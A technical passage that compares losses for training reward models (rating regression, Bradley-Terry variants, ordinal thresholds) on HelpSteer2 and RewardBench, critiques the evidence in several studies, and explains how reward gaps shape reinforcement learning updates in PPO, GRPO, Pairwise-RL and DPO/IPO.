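Weight extrapolation takes the change in weights from the regression model to the scaled Bradley-Terry model and extends it in the same direction. The resulting model led the RewardBench leaderboard in October 2024.

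The best version of rating regression scores 93.0, and the best version of scaled Bradley-Terry scores 92.7. Wang and colleagues conclude from this comparison that neither the label format nor the loss matters much, as long as training uses all the information in the labels, which for graded pairs includes the strength of the preference.

*Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* proves that small rating errors also limit the errors in predicted preferences, so the near-tie is plausible in theory. The claim about strength is harder to accept, because margin Bradley-Terry also uses strength and scored the same 91.5 as the plain loss. Only the scaled loss scored higher, by 1.2 points, and plain Bradley-Terry gained at least as much when it started from the regression weights.

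All these differences are also small relative to the noise. At a score near 92, the choice of tasks alone gives a standard error of about half a point, not counting variation between training runs. Wang and colleagues also selected checkpoints partly by RewardBench score. For each setup, they tried three learning rates, evaluated the last checkpoint and the three with the lowest validation loss, and reported the best RewardBench score. When they later removed 42 training prompts that partly overlapped with RewardBench prompts, the 93.7 score fell to 93.3, a larger change than the difference between the best regression model and scaled Bradley-Terry. The 1.5-point lead of helpfulness regression over plain Bradley-Terry is about two standard errors, so it is only suggestive.

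Their ablations are more informative about the labels than about the losses. When they trained with the scaled loss on pairs derived by subtracting ratings, the category scores averaged 92.9, no better than the 93.0 of the regression model they started from. With the annotators' own grades, the same procedure reached 93.7. This makes sense because the regression model had already learned from the ratings, whereas the grades could separate answers with equal ratings. The order of training also mattered, since rating regression that started from the scaled Bradley-Terry model reached only 92.2, below either method alone.

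Filtering the grades also seems to have helped. Removing the filter on widely spread grades lowered the score from 93.7 to 92.7, and using every annotation instead of the three most similar lowered it to 92.3. So filtering may be useful even though it exaggerates how well annotators agree.

Joint comparators trained on the same pairs did worse than every model in the table. The best one, which learned only to name the better answer, scored 90.0. One that learned to write a human-style justification before choosing scored 88.1.

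### Forty smaller models

In *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling*, Ahrabian, Jandaghi and colleagues (2025) got a very different result with the same two datasets. To find out which language models make the best starting point for a reward model, they trained each of 40 chat models (0.5 to 10.3 billion parameters) twice, once by rating regression and once with the plain Bradley-Terry loss.

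Rating regression scored higher for 37 of the 40 models, by an average of 13.1 points across all 40. Averaging their published scores by size gives:

| Size of starting model | Number of models | Rating regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 3 billion parameters | 12 | 66.2 | 61.0 |
| 3 billion or more | 28 | 79.7 | 63.2 |

To reconcile this with the 70-billion-parameter result, Ahrabian and colleagues write that the difference is much smaller for strong models such as Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, and suggest that it might disappear at 70 billion parameters. Their scores don't fit this explanation. The difference is 10.4 points for the Qwen model and 15.8 for the Gemma model, and the Gemma figure is above the average. The difference also grows with model size, from about 5 points in the group of smaller models to more than 16 in the group of larger ones.

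The Bradley-Terry scores in the table barely improve with model size. Larger language models should be better at telling good answers from bad ones, and with rating regression they were. The category scores suggest that many of the Bradley-Terry runs failed. The chat category is easy enough that every regression model scored at least 84% on it, but the Bradley-Terry versions of Falcon3-7B and Falcon3-10B scored 50.6% and 53.1%, barely better than guessing.

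### Why the two studies disagree

The two methods had very different training in the 40-model study. HelpSteer2 has about 10,000 prompts with two rated answers each, which gives these approximate amounts:

| | Rating regression | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the training data | 20,000 | 13,500 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 |
| Labels | 100,000 ratings (five per answer) | 6,766 choices |
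| Pairs with no clear winner | Included | Excluded |
| Information about strength | In the ratings | None |
| Highest learning rate tried | 0.000009 | 0.000005 |
| Adjustment after training | Weights for the five attributes | None |

For the last row, Ahrabian and colleagues combined the five predicted ratings into a weighted sum, because RewardBench requires one score per answer. They searched a grid of weights for the combination that correctly predicted the most preferences in the validation set of HelpSteer2-Preference. The grid included negative weights, which could, for example, penalise verbosity. The regression models therefore got some tuning on preference pairs in addition to their training on ratings.

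Some of these differences are too small to account for 13 points. Wang and colleagues gained only 1.2 points from preference strength. They also found no benefit from the extra attributes. Their five-attribute model, whose weights they chose on RewardBench itself, still scored slightly below the helpfulness model.

The amount of training is a more plausible explanation. With batches of 64, one pass over 6,766 pairs gives only 106 weight updates, while two passes over 20,000 rated answers give about 625 if each batch contains 64 answers. Wang and colleagues' Bradley-Terry models had only about 53 updates, but a 70-billion-parameter model may need less training to use its existing knowledge.

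Ahrabian and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-Tulu-3-8B-SFT with the plain Bradley-Terry loss, and it scored 62.1, against 84.2 with rating regression. Afsharrad and colleagues started from the same model, which allows a rough comparison. They trained it on HelpSteer2 grades with the margin loss for eight passes, and it scored 80.2. Its chat accuracy was 96.1%, compared with 65.4% in the shorter, plain Bradley-Terry run. These two runs differ in more than length, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause of the improvement, but it shows that a loss of the Bradley-Terry type can close most of the 22-point gap on this model.

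More data also helps. Xie and colleagues, who proposed reweighting pairs by the distance between answers, trained Gemma-2b-it on 80,000 pairs with ordinary Bradley-Terry and got 72.3%. In the 40-model study, the same model scored 61.8% with Bradley-Terry and 64.6% with rating regression.

However, Wang and colleagues found that a second pass over the pairs led to overfitting and lower RewardBench scores, so longer training is not a safe remedy. Ahrabian and colleagues also found more overfitting and instability with Bradley-Terry training than with regression. A developer with a small model and a few thousand labelled prompts therefore has some reason to prefer ratings. But the labels, the loss and the amount of training all changed at once in the study, so its results don't show whether squared error caused the advantage.

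### Threshold losses against margins, weights and soft labels

Afsharrad and colleagues used the same graded pairs to train with every loss, so their comparison is cleaner. They trained three language models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Zephyr-7B, on HelpSteer2 and on HelpSteer3. They tested each reward model on RewardBench and on RM-Bench, which is designed to test whether reward models notice subtle errors and resist the influence of style. This gives 12 settings for comparing six losses. The averages and wins below are calculated from their published scores.

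| Loss | RewardBench average | RM-Bench average | Settings won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric cuts | 78.5 | 63.8 | 7 |
| Scaled Bradley-Terry | 76.8 | 62.0 | 2 |
| Margin Bradley-Terry | 75.4 | 62.8 | 1 |
| All-threshold | 75.3 | 60.7 | 1 |
| Ordered logit, separate cuts | 75.1 | 60.1 | 0 |
| Soft labels | 73.8 | 59.9 | 1 |

The symmetric method won four of the six comparisons on RM-Bench and three of the six on RewardBench. Seven wins in 12 are too few to support the claim by Afsharrad and colleagues that their methods consistently match or exceed the alternatives. On the Zephyr model trained on HelpSteer2, for instance, soft labels beat the symmetric method by 3.9 points on RewardBench. The symmetric method does have the best average on both benchmarks, by 1.0 to 1.7 points over the next best loss. The comparison doesn't include plain Bradley-Terry, so the scores don't show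 how much any of these losses gains from using preference strength.

Each score comes from a single random seed, but another of their experiments gives an idea of how much scores vary for reasons unrelated to the loss. They moved a share of the training grades up or down by one step at random, retrained the Llama model with the symmetric method, and tested it again.

| Share of grades moved | RewardBench average | Reasoning category |
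|---|---|---|
| None | 84.3 | 80.4 |
| 25% | 82.8 | 77.1 |
| 50% | 82.9 | 76.4 |
| 75% | 80.8 | 72.6 |
| 100% | 84.6 | 88.1 |

It is unlikely that moving every grade improves reasoning by eight points while moving three quarters of them harms it by eight. More likely, the average can shift by several points from one run to the next. If so, a lead of one or two points over 12 settings is encouraging but not conclusive.

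A simple explanation for the stable averages is that moving a grade one step can't reverse a preference. "Slightly better" becomes either "better" or "about the same", so the model still learned which answer was better from nearly all the pairs, and both benchmarks test only that. Completely random grades can reverse a preference, and the RewardBench average fell to 75.7 when they replaced half the grades and 53.2 when they replaced all of them. Afsharrad and colleagues instead attribute the stable averages to the learned thresholds, which they say absorb systematic bias in the labels. But the one-step moves went up and down equally often, so there was hardly any bias to absorb.

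### Predicting how strong a preference is

Afsharrad and colleagues also tested whether a reward model can predict the grade, which is a more direct test of predicting quality gaps than benchmark accuracy is. The model predicts the grade whose interval contains Δ.

Their main text gives an accuracy of about 55% for the exact grade and 85% within one step, both from a validation run on HelpSteer3. On the HelpSteer2 test set of 448 pairs, the symmetric method got 29.7% exactly right and 72.5% within one step. On its training pairs, it got 60.2% and 95.7%, so much of what it had learned about preference strength did not carry over to new pairs.

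The researchers then tested whether adding thresholds to an ordinary reward model after training would give the same result. They froze models trained with three other losses and fitted thresholds to the score differences. For reference, the last row of the table shows how well one would do by always answering "about the same", estimated from the distribution of grades that Wang and colleagues published.

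| Method | Mean error, in steps | Exact | Within one step | Within two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered logit, symmetric cuts | 1.06 | 29.7% | 72.5% | 92.9% |
| Soft labels, cuts fitted later | 1.73 | 12.9% | 47.8% | 78.1% |
| Margin, cuts fitted later | 2.18 | 16.1% | 48.7% | 59.6% |
| Scaled, cuts fitted later | 2.67 | 10.9% | 37.1% | 44.0% |
| Always "about the same" (estimate) | 1.4 | 22% | 55% | 83% |

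The symmetric method clearly beats the constant answer, so it has learned something about strength. The other three do worse than the constant answer on every measure, which is suspicious because well-fitted cut points should at least match it. The likely reason is that Afsharrad and colleagues fitted the cut points on the models' training pairs. A model that has partly memorised its training pairs gives them larger gaps than it gives new pairs of the same grade, so cut points fitted to the training pairs are wrong for new ones. The margin model's mean error was 0.99 steps on the training pairs and 2.18 on the test pairs.

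Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that a model must learn the thresholds and the scores together. Their experiment doesn't establish this, because thresholds fitted on separate validation pairs might have done much better.

### Does the fall in error size survive rescaling?

When a reward model scores the worse answer higher, the error margin is the difference between the two scores. On RewardBench, the model trained with plain Bradley-Terry made 433 errors with an average margin of 3.83. The model trained with the symmetric method made 282 errors, and its average margin was 87% smaller, at 0.50. Afsharrad and colleagues conclude that their model makes mistakes mostly on ambiguous pairs and with low confidence, which would make it safer for reinforcement learning.

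An error margin, however, is in the units of the model's own scores. Dividing every score from the Bradley-Terry model by 7.6 would reduce its average error margin from 3.83 to 0.50 without changing how it ranks any pair. The two models' scores probably do differ in scale, because Bradley-Terry gaps keep growing over several training passes, while the penalty on the cut points limits the size of the symmetric method's scores.

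The largest errors, about 20 for Bradley-Terry and 2.5 for the symmetric method, fit this explanation because each is about five times that method's average. Two distributions can share that ratio and still differ in shape, so this doesn't prove that scale explains the whole difference. A fair test would divide each model's error margins by its typical gap on the pairs it ranks correctly, but Afsharrad and colleagues don't report that gap for RewardBench.

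The large margins are a fault when read as probabilities, because they are far too confident. A margin of 20 in log-odds means odds of nearly 500 million to one in favour of the wrong answer. A developer can correct much of this overconfidence after training by dividing all scores by one constant, chosen so that the predicted probabilities match held-out choices.

The 35% fall in the number of errors doesn't depend on scale, but it is hard to reconcile with the main results. With 282 errors, the symmetric model would have passed 90.6% of the 2,985 tasks. In the main table, the model with the same loss, starting point and dataset exceeded that level only in chat, the smallest category, and scored 72.8% on harder chat and 80.4% on reasoning. The error counts may come from a different checkpoint.

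### The missing test of gap regression

None of these experiments used gap regression. Wang and colleagues tested rating regression, as did Ahrabian and colleagues. Afsharrad and colleagues used the sigmoid instead of squared error in all their losses.

A search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found no study comparing Bradley-Terry training with squared error on the quality gap, whether the gaps come from human grades or from differences between a language-model judge's scores. This was a single search, so such a study may well exist.

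The closest substitute for gap regression is the all-threshold loss, which also uses grades only through their average once its cuts are fixed. Across the 12 settings, it did about as well as ordered logit with separate cuts and slightly worse than the margin and scaled losses. This is weak evidence about gap regression because the all-threshold loss learns the spacing of the grades and, unlike squared error, never penalizes a predicted gap for being too large when the label is +3.

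HelpSteer2 contains the ratings and grades needed for a direct test. One comparison would be between a model trained on the graded pairs with the Bradley-Terry loss and one trained on the same pairs with squared error on the gap, to isolate the effect of the loss and the strength labels. Another would be between a model trained on the helpfulness rating of each answer and one trained only on the differences between those ratings, to isolate the effect of learning the offset that two answers share. Both comparisons would require equal amounts of training, several random seeds and checkpoints chosen without looking at the benchmark.

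### What benchmark accuracy can't show

Even a direct test would be of limited use if it reported only accuracy on RewardBench. A task counts as correct whenever Δ has the right sign, however large or small Δ is. In this invented example, two models predict the gaps for two pairs:

| | True gap +1 | True gap +3 | Accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | −0.2 | +3.0 | 50% | 0.72 |
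| Model 2 | +3.0 | +0.1 | 100% | 6.21 |

Model 2 has perfect accuracy even though it gets the gap sizes backwards. Model 1 predicts the gaps far better but ranks the close pair incorrectly. Squared error penalizes a small error only slightly, even when it flips the sign of the predicted gap, so gap regression may trade accuracy on close pairs for better estimates of large gaps. A benchmark that scores only the sign would measure the lost accuracy but not the improved estimates.

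The original RewardBench also leaves little room to separate good models. In Wang and colleagues' comparison, every rating-regression and Bradley-Terry model scored at least 95% on chat. The harder chat category leaves more room, but some of its labels come from GPT-4. Their best model scored 85.7% in that category, compared with 91.4% for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B. The two models were within 2.2 points of each other on the parts labelled by people, but the Skywork model led by 10.8 to 19.2 points on the parts labelled by GPT-4, possibly because its training data included GPT-4's judgements.

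Outright labelling mistakes seem to be rare. Ahrabian and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 50 tasks, drawn from those that their ten best models most often failed. The majority agreed with the benchmark's label on 98% of the tasks.

RM-Bench is far from saturated. In its hard pairs, the worse answer has the more elaborate style, and 34 of Afsharrad and colleagues' 36 reward models scored below 50% on them. Most of the 36 also scored close to 50% on code. Changing the loss made little difference to the code scores, which suggests that the models' ability to judge code, or the training data, limited them.

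In RewardBench 2, the harder 2025 successor to RewardBench, models pick the best of four answers, so guessing gets about 25% instead of 50%. At its release, models scored about 20 points lower on it on average than on the original. Most of it still tests only the order of scores, but its "ties" category also takes some account of the size of the gaps between them. A prompt in this category, such as "name a colour of the rainbow", has several equally good answers, and part of the score depends on whether the gap between the correct and incorrect answers is larger than the spread among the correct ones. Gap regression should suit this category if the training data include pairs labelled 0, since those labels pull the scores of equally good answers together. However, a model can get full marks in this category without its gaps matching any scale of quality.

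## How predicted gaps become rewards for reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, the order of the scores matters, and so do the distances between them, which affect how much probability training moves from one answer to another. Some widely used algorithms keep those distances, and others discard part of them.

### The optimum under a KL penalty

With a KL penalty, training looks for the language model π that maximises

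average of r(x, y) − β KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The average is over answers y that π generates, π_ref is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For a single prompt, writing out the KL divergence and collecting terms turns this into

−β KL(π ‖ π*) + a constant, where π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

and Z(x) makes the probabilities sum to 1. A KL divergence is zero when the two distributions match and positive otherwise, so π* is the optimum. Dividing its probability for A by its probability for B cancels Z(x):

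π*(A)/π*(B) = π_ref(A)/π_ref(B) × e^(Δ/β).

A predicted gap of Δ multiplies the odds of the higher-scored answer over the other by e^(Δ/β). With β = 0.5, a gap of 1 multiplies these odds by 7.4 and a gap of 2 by 54.6.

Adding a constant to every score for a prompt does not change the optimal policy, so it does not matter that both pairwise losses leave this offset undetermined. The scale of the scores does matter, because doubling every score has the same effect on the optimal policy as halving β, the KL penalty coefficient. A developer who replaces Bradley-Terry training with gap regression and keeps the old β will unintentionally change the strength of the KL penalty relative to the reward.

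Retuning β corrects a difference in overall scale but not a difference in spacing. In the earlier example with ten annotators, pair 1 had nine slight preferences for A and one for B, and pair 2 had seven strong preferences for A and three slight ones for B. With β = 0.5, the two methods multiply the odds of A by these amounts:

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry training | 81 | 5.4 |
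| Gap regression | 5.0 | 37 |

No choice of β makes the rows agree, because they put the two pairs in opposite order.

Many developers now train without a KL penalty. Lambert reports that the penalty has become less common since the field moved towards tasks with checkable answers, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) lists five training runs that omit it. Without the penalty (β = 0), the optimum puts all the probability on the highest-scoring answer to each prompt, however large or small its lead. Real training stops well short of that point, so the gaps still affect the model by changing the size of each update.

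### From rewards to advantages

The algorithms never compute π*. They generate answers and, for each one, move the weights in the direction

advantage × ∇ log π(y | x).

The advantage is the answer's reward minus a baseline. Training makes the answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Three common algorithms differ mainly in how they get the baseline.

REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline generates several answers to the same prompt and subtracts from each answer's reward the average reward of the other answers. The gradient estimate stays unbiased because each answer's baseline excludes its own reward.

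PPO (proximal policy optimization) trains a separate value network to predict the final reward from the prompt and the tokens so far. Each token gets its own advantage, based on how the outcome compares with that prediction. PPO also clips its updates, so once a batch has moved a token's probability in the desired direction by more than a set fraction, that token contributes no further gradient until the next batch. A large advantage moves the probability faster, but clipping limits the total change.

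GRPO (group relative policy optimization) has no value network. It generates a group of answers to one prompt and computes

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.

These are the advantages for a few groups of three rewards:

| Rewards | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 100, 101, 102 | −1.5, 0, 1.5 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
| 0, 10, 20 | −15, 0, 15 | −1.22, 0, 1.22 |
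| 0, 1, 6 | −3.5, −2, 5.5 | −0.89, −0.51, 1.40 |

Both methods cancel any constant added to all the rewards, and GRPO also cancels their scale, but neither cancels the relative spacing between them. When the rewards are 0, 1 and 2, the middle answer has an advantage of 0, so training pushes its probability neither up nor down. When they are 0, 1 and 6, its advantage in GRPO is −0.51 (or −0.41 in implementations that divide by the sample standard deviation), so training makes it less likely even though it beat one of the other two. An error in the spacing can therefore reverse the direction of an update even if the reward model ranks every answer correctly.

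In a group of two, GRPO's advantages are +1 and −1 regardless of the size of the gap, unless the rewards are equal. In larger groups, the advantages keep some information about the relative sizes of gaps within a prompt, but not between prompts. A prompt whose answers score 0, 0.1 and 0.2 produces the same advantages as one whose answers score 0, 10 and 20.

That loss is harmful if the gaps measure quality, because the division then gives trivial differences the same influence as important ones and amplifies noise on prompts where all the answers are about equally good. But Bradley-Terry gaps also shrink on prompts where annotators are less consistent, and the division removes that distortion. A developer who pays for strength labels to learn which prompts have large quality gaps has more reason to avoid the division.

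Lambert describes a similar problem on tasks where answers are either right or wrong. The standard deviation is small when nearly all the answers are right or nearly all are wrong, so dividing by it gives those prompts larger advantages. A variant called Dr. GRPO skips this division, which makes its advantage equal to the leave-one-out advantage times a constant. However, this weakens the signal from hard prompts where only one or two answers succeed. The five runs in *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* also subtract the group mean without dividing. Their optimiser, AdamW, rescales gradients by their recent size, so multiplying every reward by the same constant should change little, but the relative sizes of the gaps on different prompts still affect training.

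The effect of reward scale also depends on where the KL penalty is applied. PPO and leave-one-out REINFORCE usually subtract the penalty from the reward, so rescaling the rewards acts like changing β. GRPO usually adds the penalty to the loss after normalising the rewards. Multiplying every reward by ten then leaves the balance between reward and penalty unchanged, but each prompt in effect has its own penalty coefficient, roughly β times the standard deviation of its rewards. Prompts with widely spread rewards therefore get the strongest penalty relative to those rewards.

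### Offsets that a value network has to learn

A group baseline removes a prompt's arbitrary offset exactly, whereas PPO's value network has to learn the offset. Until it does, every answer to a prompt with generally high scores looks better than expected.

Reward centering fixes the offset during reward-model training instead. Agarwal, Abdelaziz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRM*, used it for models that score calls to external software. They penalised

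η (r_A + r_B)², with η = 0.01,

in addition to the Bradley-Terry loss. (Their formula adds this term to a quantity that training maximises, where a penalty needs a minus sign.) The penalty pulls the average of the two scores towards zero and leaves their difference free. This sets the offset by convention, since two excellent answers and two poor ones would both average about zero.

### Changing the spacing on purpose

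Some developers reshape the scores before computing advantages. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) applies a sigmoid to reward-model scores, relative to a reference answer, to make training more stable. In its simplest form, the new reward is

σ(r(x, y) − r(x, reference)).

If the reference scores 0, the sigmoid converts answer scores of 0, 1 and 6 into rewards of 0.50, 0.73 and 0.998. The middle answer's GRPO advantage rises from −0.51 with raw scores to −0.06, because the sigmoid shrinks the best answer's lead. The new reward is the predicted probability that an answer beats the reference if the scores come from a Bradley-Terry model, but not if they come from gap regression.

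*RankBuffer* (2026) goes further by ranking the answers in a group and giving them evenly spaced rewards from −1 to 1, so three answers always get −1, 0 and 1. *GOPO* (2026) also trains on ranked rewards. *RankBuffer* argues that a language-model judge scoring answers one at a time often gives several of them nearly the same score, which leaves GRPO with vanishing or noisy advantages. Ranks always spread the answers out, even when they are equally good, so a negligible difference has the same effect as a large one. With rank rewards, the choice between Bradley-Terry training and gap regression matters only where the two methods would order the answers differently.

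### Comparators and the order of the answers

Let d(A, B) be the gap that a joint comparator outputs for two answers. If the gap is to behave like a difference between scores, swapping the answers must flip its sign:

d(B, A) = −d(A, B).

A model that scores each answer separately satisfies this automatically. A comparator doesn't, because it reads one answer first and may favour a position. The surest remedy is to run it in both orders and use

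½ [d(A, B) − d(B, A)],

which flips sign exactly but doubles the cost. Training on both orders of every pair reduces the bias without guaranteeing that it disappears. A third option is a penalty on disagreement between the two orders during training. If the comparator only names a winner, the two orders can contradict each other. *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026) judges each pair both ways and drops ties from training.

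The other difficulty is the number of comparisons. A group of n answers has n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a group of 16 needs 120 comparisons, or 240 if every pair is compared in both orders. Comparing each answer with one reference answer takes only n comparisons. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) picks one answer in the group at random as the reference and compares it with each of the others in both orders, which takes 2(n − 1) comparisons, or 30 for a group of 16.

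If the comparator's gaps are consistent, changing the reference shifts every reward by the same constant. This leaves the advantages unchanged, so any reference would lead to the same update. In practice the choice matters, because a reference far below all the new answers may push every comparison to the end of the comparator's scale. *RankBuffer* therefore keeps an ordered list of earlier answers to each prompt. A judge places each new answer in that list, then ranks any answers that land in the same slot against each other. The list gains better answers as the language model improves. In its main run, the method used about nine judge requests per group of eight answers, whereas comparing every pair would take 28.

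### One reward per answer

Reinforcement learning needs one reward for each answer, so a table of pairwise gaps has to become a list of scores. Let d_ij be the gap between answers i and j. The scores that fit the table best by least squares minimise

Σ (s_i − s_j − d_ij)², summed over all pairs.

Setting the slope with respect to s_i to zero gives

Σ_j (s_i − s_j) = Σ_j d_ij.

Only differences matter, so the scores may sum to zero. The left side is then n × s_i, and

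s_i = (1/n) Σ_j d_ij.

Each answer's reward is the average of its predicted gaps with all n answers in the group, including a gap of 0 with itself. Averaging over only the other n − 1 answers would multiply every reward by n/(n − 1).

Suppose a comparator puts A ahead of B by 1, B ahead of C by 1, and A ahead of C by 3. These gaps are inconsistent, since the first two add up to 2. The averages are

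- A: (0 + 1 + 3)/3 = 1.33
- B: (−1 + 0 + 1)/3 = 0
- C: (−3 − 1 + 0)/3 = −1.33

| Pair | Comparator's gap | Fitted gap | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| A − B | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| B − C | 1 | 1.33 | −0.33 |
| A − C | 3 | 2.67 | +0.33 |

The gaps in the table are inconsistent by 1, and least squares spreads this inconsistency evenly over the three pairs. The residual is the part of the comparator's output that no assignment of one score per answer can reproduce. It may come from random error, from uneven steps on the grading scale (if two slight improvements together count as a large one), or from qualities that affect the comparator's output only when two particular answers are compared side by side. The residual alone does not distinguish these causes.

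The size of the residual shows how much of the table the scores fail to capture. In this example the squared residuals add up to 0.33 and the squared gaps to 11, so the scores account for about 97% of the total. If instead A beat B by 1, B beat C by 1 and C beat A by 1, all three averages would be 0 and the residual would be the whole table. Training would then get no signal from the group, even though the comparator predicted a clear gap in every pair.

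*Tournament-GRPO* (2026) includes a baseline that rewards each answer by its win rate over all pairs in the group, rather than by its average gap. This is a Borda count, so a narrow win counts as much as a wide one.

The choice of comparisons also affects how noisy the rewards are. If each comparison has an independent error with variance v, the least-squares scores for 16 answers have these errors:

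| Comparisons | Number | Error variance of the gap between two answers |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, once | 120 | 0.125v |
| Each answer with an outside reference | 16 | 2v |
| Each answer with one of the group, both orders | 30 | v, or 0.5v if one of the two is the reference |
| Ring, each answer with the next | 16 | 0.94v for neighbours, up to 4v for opposite answers |
| Eight separate pairs, both orders | 16 | 0.5v within a pair, undefined between pairs |

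Comparing every pair takes 7.5 times as many comparisons as using an outside reference and cuts the variance by a factor of 16, so it is more efficient per comparison if the developer has enough compute. Among the designs that need fewer comparisons, the outside reference is more accurate on average than the ring. Separate pairs fail Bradley's requirement for a connected design, in which comparisons link all the answers directly or indirectly. An excellent answer paired with an even better one therefore counts as a loser, and no other comparison corrects this.

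If a comparator always favours the first position by the same amount, this bias is harmless when each response is compared with an outside reference that always takes the same position. The bias adds the same constant to every reward, and subtracting the baseline removes it.

### Pairwise-RL

*A Unified Pairwise Framework for RLHF* (Xu, Zuo and colleagues at ByteDance, 2025) introduces Pairwise-RL, a full training method built around a comparator. The paper argues that the same difference in Bradley-Terry scores means different things on different prompts, so reinforcement learning may give it too much or too little weight. Pairwise-RL instead rewards an answer according to its predicted probability of beating a reference answer to the same prompt.

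1. The comparator is a language model that reads the prompt and both answers and predicts "yes" or "no" to whether one is better. Xu and colleagues trained it on 261,760 pairs that people had labelled.
2. Each batch contains both orders of a pair. A penalty with a weight of 0.1 charges the squared difference between the probability of "yes" in one order and of "no" in the other. They kept the weight small so that some difference between the positions could remain.
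3. During reinforcement learning, the reward is the average of those two probabilities. If the comparator gives the new answer a probability of 0.8 in one order and 0.6 in the other, the reward is 0.7. An answer identical to the reference gets exactly 0.5.
4. PPO then maximises this reward minus a KL penalty.

The comparator learns from win/loss labels, so it outputs a probability of preference, not a quality gap. The reward is σ(Δ), where Δ is the score difference between the new answer and the reference, and it flattens at both ends. Raising Δ from 0 to 1 adds 0.23 to the reward, while raising it from 4 to 5 adds only 0.011. Xu and colleagues regard this as a protection against reward hacking, because a language model that already beats the reference easily gains little from pushing the score higher. However, an answer that is far worse than the reference also gains little from a real improvement,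 so the method weakens the signal on prompts where the language model most needs to improve.

The limited range also limits how far the optimal policy can shift the odds between two answers. Rewards between 0 and 1 differ by at most 1, so with β = 0.5 the odds can change by a factor of at most 7.4. In GRPO, dividing by the standard deviation would re-expand the flattened differences and undo much of the protection. Pairwise-RL uses PPO, which doesn't include this step in its basic form.

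PPO needs a value network, which creates a difficulty. The reward depends on the reference answer, but the language model can't see that answer while it writes. A value network that reads the reference can predict the reward accurately but then evaluates a different situation from the one the language model is in. A value network that doesn't read it lacks information that determines the reward. Xu and colleagues tried both. For the second option they trained an ordinary reward model, r_p, to imitate the comparator by minimising

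(comparator's reward − (r_p(x, y) − r_p(x, y*)))²,

where y* is the reference. The value network learns from r_p, while the language model's own updates use the comparator.

This loss is gap regression with the comparator's output as the label. The comparator outputs 0.5 for two identical answers, but their score difference must be 0. The reward model can reduce this mismatch only by learning to recognise reference answers and score them too low. Subtracting 0.5 from the label would remove the problem.

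### Comparators that state a grade

A newer kind of comparator writes out its reasoning and then states numbers. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) trains a language model to read two answers and give each a helpfulness score, along with a grade for the strength of the preference. The training itself uses reinforcement learning, with a reward of

− C₁ × (1 if the format is wrong) − |error in score 1| − |error in score 2| − C₂ × |error in the grade|.

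*Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), Nvidia's report on one of its open language models, uses the same formula for two answers, with C₁ = 10 and C₂ = 1. Its helpfulness scores run from 1 to 5. Its comparison grades run from 1 (the first answer is far better) to 6 (the second is far better), with no grade for a tie. The training data include every pair in both orders.

The last term makes this method similar to gap regression, and the two terms before it make it similar to rating regression. All three terms use absolute error, whereas the methods described so far use squared error. Average absolute error is lowest at the median, so a comparator trained this way learns to predict the median grade instead of the mean. On pair 2, the median is +3 and the mean is +1.8, so the comparator would predict the strongest possible preference, as if nobody had disagreed. The six-point scale also makes the step from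 a slight preference for one answer to a slight preference for the other the same size as every other step, whereas that step is two units on the scale from −3 to +3.

The grade matters less in the next stage, training the language model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* arranges 16 answers in a ring and compares each with the next, so every answer appears once first and once second. An answer's base reward is the average of its helpfulness scores from those two comparisons. The grade is used only when the two answers in a comparison have equal scores. The method then adds 3.5 minus the grade to the first score and subtracts the same amount from the second.

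This rule distorts the spacing. If two answers both score 4 and the grade is 2, the adjusted scores are 5.5 and 2.5, a gap of 3. If they score 4 and 3 and the grade is 1, the strongest available, the gap stays at 1. Averaging the grades directly would use the strength information more consistently, but with only a ring of comparisons, the least-squares rewards would be noisy. The helpfulness scores avoid this noise to the extent that they don't depend on which neighbour an answer was compared with.

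Later models in the family changed the comparisons. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) uses the same kind of comparator on every pair of answers, for a higher-quality signal, and combines the scores in the same way. To train its chat specialist, *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) compares each answer with one fixed answer from another open model, Gemma 4 31B-it, instead of with the others in its group. It also replaces the overall score with the mean of scores on separate criteria. This mean can take more values than a single whole-number score, which should make exact ties less common.

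*Writing-Zero* (2025) uses a comparator for creative writing that generates principles for judging the pair, then a critique, and then a score for each answer from 0 to 10, with decimals. The training pairs were filtered to favour those that an ordinary reward model scored far apart. Few of them are therefore close, which is a disadvantage if the comparator's scores are meant to show when two answers are nearly equal.

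### Training the language model on gaps directly

The formula for the optimum also works in reverse. For a pair of answers, let

h = log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) − log(π(B)/π_ref(B)),

which is how far training has moved the log-odds between them. At the optimum,

βh = r(x, A) − r(x, B).

The language model's own probabilities therefore imply a reward gap, and a developer can train the model on preference pairs without a reinforcement learning algorithm. DPO (direct preference optimization) replaces Δ in the Bradley-Terry loss with βh. If a share p of annotators prefer A, DPO trains h towards log(p/(1 − p))/β. As with a reward model, the target is infinite when all annotators agree.

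IPO (identity preference optimization), which Azar and colleagues proposed, uses squared error instead. With A as the winner, its loss is

(h − 1/(2β))².

IPO gives the winner of every pair the same finite target. When a fraction p of annotators prefer A and the rest prefer B, the targets average to h = (2p − 1)/(2β), so IPO is gap regression on win/loss labels, applied to the language model itself. With β = 0.5 and 90% of annotators preferring A, IPO multiplies the odds of A by 2.2, while DPO multiplies them by 81.

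IPO uses no information about the strength of a preference. Reward-difference distillation takes the target from a trained reward model:

(βh − Δ)².

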